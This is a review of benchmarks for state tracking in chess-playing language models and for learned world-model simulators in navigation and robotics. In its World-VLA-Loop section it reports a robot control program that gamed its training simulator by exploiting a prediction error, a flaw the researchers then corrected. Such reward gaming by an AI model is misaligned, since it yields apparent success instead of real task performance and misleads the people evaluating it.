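The tests on chess and Othello models rely on a known set of training games and a program that applies the rules exactly. With general-purpose language models, testers still have the program but rarely know the training data. Learned simulators, which predict the effects of actions in a physical or artificial environment, often have known training data but no exact rules to check them against.

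### What the prompt leaves for a language model to do

Language models learn from text collections that probably include many chess games. Developers rarely publish the full contents, so a tester can't be sure that an existing human game is held out. Games played after the data was collected are safer, but their openings will still repeat those of earlier games. A newly generated random game almost certainly departs from every published game within a few plies.

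A tester who doesn't have the training games can still check whether a model handles human play better than random play by comparing its results on recent human games and random games of the same lengths. But the tester can't tell how much of any difference comes from memorized positions without training games to search for matches.

Both kinds of game also need the same prompt, since the prompt determines which skills the test covers:

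| The prompt supplies | The model still has to | An illegal move may come from |
|---|---|---|
| The moves so far | Track the board, apply the rules and write the move correctly | A wrong board, a rule error or a formatting error |
| The current board | Apply the rules and write the move correctly | A rule error or a formatting error |
| The board and all legal moves | Pick a move from the list and write it correctly | A failure to follow instructions or a formatting error |

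*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes existing chess tests for language models as ad hoc and narrow. Differences between prompts make the scores even harder to compare.

In *ChessArena* (2025), the prompt gives the board as a FEN string. The program first searches the model's reply for a move in the form g1f3, then for one in standard chess notation, where the same move is Nf3. A program that accepted only the first form would count Nf3 as an error even when the move was legal.

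A tester can estimate how many errors come from formatting by giving the model a legal move and asking it to return that move in the required form. The tester should count unreadable answers separately from readable moves that break the rules.

### Asking for the board after a list of moves

In Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark (2025), as Walker and Lyons describe it, a pretrained language model is given a list of moves in PGN, the usual format for recording chess games, and must produce the exact final board. The model doesn't choose any moves, so its playing style can't affect the score.

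Exact matching penalizes small slips in notation. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, the row with Black's knight on c6 is "2n5" in FEN, meaning two empty squares, a black knight and five empty squares. A model that writes "2n4" describes only seven squares, so the string is invalid even though the knight is in the right place. A tester could also ask for a plain list of pieces and squares. If the list is right and the string is wrong, the model has probably tracked the board and made a formatting error.

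Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, score the predicted board by the moves it allows instead of the share of squares that are right. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads a list of moves and writes the resulting board.
2. A program plays random continuations of m moves that are legal on the predicted board.
3. It calculates the share that are also legal on the true board. This is the precision.
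4. It repeats the procedure in the other direction, from the true board to the predicted one, to get the recall.

One test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used 10,000 Lichess games in groups of 2,000, with each group cut to a different length, from 5 to 50 moves. For four-move continuations, average precision fell from about 0.6 to 0.015 as the games got longer. If each of the four moves had the same chance of being legal on the true board, that chance would be about 88% for the shortest games and 35% for the longest.

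The paper also reports that the probability of a legal next move stays near one. This is hard to reconcile with the 35%, unless the probability refers to moves that GPT-4o proposed itself.

All the games were human, so the results don't show a gap between human and random play. Longer games require more updates to the board, but they also move past the well-known openings, and either could explain the decline. Testing random games of the same lengths would help separate these explanations. If precision were already far below 0.6 after five random moves, unfamiliar play would have to be part of the explanation.

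Harang and colleagues warn that the wording of the prompt and letting the model write out intermediate reasoning can each substantially change the answers. A model that writes the board after each move makes only one update at a time. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) includes a task of this kind, in which the model receives a board and a single move, such as a knight capturing on e5, and must produce the next board.

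Such a task can show whether a model makes errors on individual moves or only over a long sequence. A tester could run the same task on boards from human and random games to see whether single updates are harder on unfamiliar boards.

### Counting illegal moves in full games

In *LLM Chess* (2025), language models play whole games, many of them against an opponent that moves at random. Balogh and Jelasity also used a random opponent, but in *LLM Chess* the model can request the current board and the list of legal moves, so it doesn't have to remember the game. Completing a game shows that the model can follow the procedure over many turns, but not that it can track the state from a list of moves.

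Even with this help, many models in the paper struggled to complete games. The *LLM Chess* project page reports that models from 2024 often made up illegal moves or failed to keep the dialog going. In 2025, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did so well against the random opponent that the developers added a chess engine as a stronger opponent. Random moves by an opponent therefore don't necessarily cause a language model to fail if it can look up the board.

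The *LLM Chess* leaderboard also measures how much of a game the model gets through. A figure of 50% means that the model's games were cut short after an average of 100 of the 200 allowed moves. Illegal moves and answers in the wrong format can both cut a game short, so this figure doesn't separate rule errors from formatting errors.

The benchmark provides no direct evidence of a gap between human and random play. The engine and the random player differ in both strength and the familiarity of their moves, and the leaderboard combines results against both into one rating. For a fair comparison, a tester could start games from positions from human and random play at the same ply, use the same prompt and opponent, and count illegal moves per model move.

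More recent figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), as summarized by Anthropic's model Claude in July 2026. The benchmark's *coherence* score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. Neither share can exceed one, so a coherence of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move. The last column of the table estimates the error rate per move, assuming 40 model moves per game and independent errors.

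| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Illegal moves, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 0.22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 0.28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 19.0% | 0.51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 0.65% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 0.81% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest playing strength but only the third-highest coherence.

According to the summary, language models fail because they don't maintain an adequate internal representation of the board. The main evidence is that a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. This doesn't establish the cause, because the list gives the model the result of applying the rules and also shows it how to write a move. It's also unclear from the summary whether the ordinary prompt includes the board. If it does, the model may have failed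 to apply the rules to a board it was given.

Picking a move from a list requires no knowledge of chess, yet the model still failed 27% of the time. At least some of its errors must therefore come from formatting or from not following instructions. The same problems may have contributed to the 8% figure.

Other benchmarks use unfamiliar positions but don't measure legality. Epoch AI (2025) generates chess puzzles by program and gives the model the board position. Each puzzle has one best move according to Stockfish, and any other move counts as wrong, even if it is legal. The highest score was below 40% in December 2025, but the scores don't show how many of the wrong moves were illegal.

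A blog post on Lichess describes a test that uses positions reached by random moves, so that a model can't rely on positions it has seen. The test also transforms the board in ways that preserve the relations between the pieces, and checks whether the model gives both versions the same evaluation. Left-right reflection is a fair test only if neither player can still castle, because castling differs between the kingside and queenside. Since the check only compares the model's two evaluations, it doesn't require knowing the correct one. Similar checks are therefore useful for learned simulators, where an exact answer may be unavailable.

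### Simulators that ignore the action

A learned simulator, often called a *world model*, takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. A robot can use one to try out many possible actions before choosing one to perform. This works only if the predictions are also correct for actions that aren't in the training data.

Suppose an agent in a corridor always walks right in the recorded data. A simulator that ignores the action and always predicts a step to the right makes no errors on these recordings. If a planner tries a step to the left, the simulator still predicts a step to the right.

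Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give the general argument. Let T(s, a) be the true next state after action a in state s, and let π(s) be the action the expert always takes there. The predictor

F(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has zero error on the expert's data, although its output doesn't depend on a. If two actions in the same state have different results, F can't be right about both. Only a test that includes actions the expert didn't take can expose the error.

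They looked for this problem by holding the state fixed and changing the action. For a training state s with recorded action a, they calculated

S(s) = (1/|A|) × Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

where the sum runs over the alternative actions a′ in a fixed set A, and φ is the model's internal representation or prediction. A small S means that changing the action hardly changes the model's response. In a simple navigation task, for example, A contains nine actions, one for each combination of −1, 0 and 1 in the two directions. All of them lie within the range of the training actions.

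The model responded less to its action input in parts of the environment where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behavior. In Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, experts far from the block nearly always move toward it, and the model was less sensitive there to which action it received.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a prediction is wrong. An agent next to a wall, for instance, has fewer possible outcomes. A tester could calculate the same score for the true simulator and compare the two. Training another model on random actions would show whether the weak regions disappear without the expert's habits.

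### When the goal changes

AnyGoal also tests whether simulators work for new goals. It has eight variants of four familiar tasks, with 400 recorded episodes for each variant. Statistical checks confirm that the individual positions and actions remain within the training range, so only their combinations are unusual. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block it pushed in training.

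The table shows how often a planner succeeded with each of three of the models. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model learn from images, while the third model receives the true positions and other physical variables.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
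| Place the block in a new orientation | 46.0% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from its usual goal | 56.7% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Move around without touching the peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Extract the peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

A simulator trained on expert behavior can still work for new goals. The model given the true state learned from the same Push-T recordings and succeeded in every Avoid-T episode, so LeWorldModel's failure there must depend partly on how it represents the images. Sensorimotor World Model also performed well on Avoid-T, possibly because its training includes inferring the action from consecutive states, which encourages it to retain what actions change. But its performance still dropped sharply on the tasks that require moving the block in a new way.

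Contact between objects was harder for all three models. Even with the true state, success fell from 74.0% when inserting the peg to 16.7% when extracting it. But the new tasks may simply be harder to plan. Running the same planner with the real physics simulator would show how much of each drop comes from the learned model.

Prediction error alone can make a model look better or worse than it is. Placing the block in a new orientation multiplied the error over five steps by 476 for the model given the true state and by 8 for LeWorldModel. But the first model's error on the training task was only 0.000005, so even a small increase produced a large ratio, and it still planned more successfully than LeWorldModel.

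When the goal changed in a two-room navigation task, the prediction error of another simulator, DriftWorld, fell to about 1% of its original value, but its planning success also fell, from 90% to 73%. A tester should measure both prediction error and planning success, because a planner can tolerate some prediction errors and fail completely because of others.

### A missing goal state

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, found that distracting motion can also make a simulator ignore actions. They added moving cells that the agent couldn't influence to FourRooms, a 13-by-13 grid. With 30 of these cells, the average distance between the model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002. The validation loss kept improving because the model was getting better at predicting the moving cells.

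The usual practice of choosing the version with the lowest validation loss can then select a bad model. In 17 of 36 training runs on the Atari game Freeway, it selected a version whose predictions depended little on the action. Developers could reject such versions by also measuring how much the predictions differ between actions.

The same paper reports a separate FourRooms failure caused by a single state missing from the training data. Each training episode ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps began with the agent on the goal. When the agent was on the goal, the model's representation placed it 10.5 cells from its true position, compared with an error of about 0.005 cells for every other cell.

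The planner searched for action sequences that the model predicted would end at the goal. Because the model represented the goal incorrectly, no simulated sequence reached it, and planning success was 0.00. The model had perfect scores for prediction, longer simulated sequences and position on data like the training data, which never included the agent standing on the goal.

Li, Fei and colleagues then let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data. Planning success rose to 1.00 for both model variants in every training run, while the ordinary scores stayed the same. The evidence for the cause is strong because they changed only the data collection. The fix was easy in a small grid where they could identify the missing state, but a robot's training data may lack far more states, and it may be unclear which ones matter.

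The failure became visible when the researchers used the simulator for planning. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) generalize this kind of test in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent first explores a small grid world without a reward. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, detect a change in the environment's rules or plan a route to a target. The benchmark has 43 environments and 129 tasks. The 517 people tested did substantially better than five leading AI models.

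These tasks can reveal gaps that predictions on recorded interactions miss, and they don't require access to a model's internals. But the agent chooses what to explore, so a low score doesn't show that the model learned the wrong rules from good data. Warrier and colleagues attribute the human advantage partly to better exploration. To test learning alone, a researcher could give people and models the same recorded interactions.

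### A contrary report from robotics

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a simulator that predicts video of a robot arm from an initial image and a sequence of movements. They report that it faithfully follows entirely new sequences. They first trained it on 35,000 recordings of 23 simulated tasks, including attempts that narrowly failed, then adapted it to each new task with up to 100 recordings.

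The claim about new sequences rests on four examples. In one, the arm moves forward, backward and from side to side instead of completing its task. The generated videos look plausible and match the real motion, but four examples without a score can't show how often the simulator is right. The sequences are new as a whole, but the arm and many of its individual movements are familiar.

The paper also tested whether the simulator predicts success or failure correctly. The outcome in the generated video matched the real outcome in 78% to 94% of samples, depending on the task, with 50 samples per task. The paper describes these samples as "within set", so the figures probably measure accuracy on familiar cases. They also don't measure whether the arm and objects were in the right places along the way.

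There is better evidence that the range of training data matters. When Liu, Bai and colleagues left out examples of small mistakes leading to failure, agreement between the simulator's predictions and the actual outcomes fell from 92% to 60% on one simulated task, from 90% to 66% on another and from 90% to 54% on a real robot task.

They also used the simulator to train a program that controls the robot. After training, the number of successes in 30 physical attempts rose from 4 to 11 for placing a cup and from 8 to 12 for pushing a cube. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to be useful, although the cube-pushing improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

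During this training, however, the control program learned to exploit an error in the first version of the simulator. It moved the arm in front of the cube, where the simulator incorrectly predicted what would happen. The researchers recorded the program's behavior on the real robot, added those recordings to the training data and repeated the process, much like DAgger in imitation learning. The program then succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the cup and 16 of 30 with the cube.

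This is a more demanding test than the four examples, because training pushes the control program toward any action that the simulator wrongly rewards. To test the original claim directly, a researcher could start the robot from the same position many times and run familiar and unfamiliar action sequences of equal length. Comparing the predicted and actual positions of the arm and objects would show whether the simulator is less accurate on unfamiliar sequences, and by how much.
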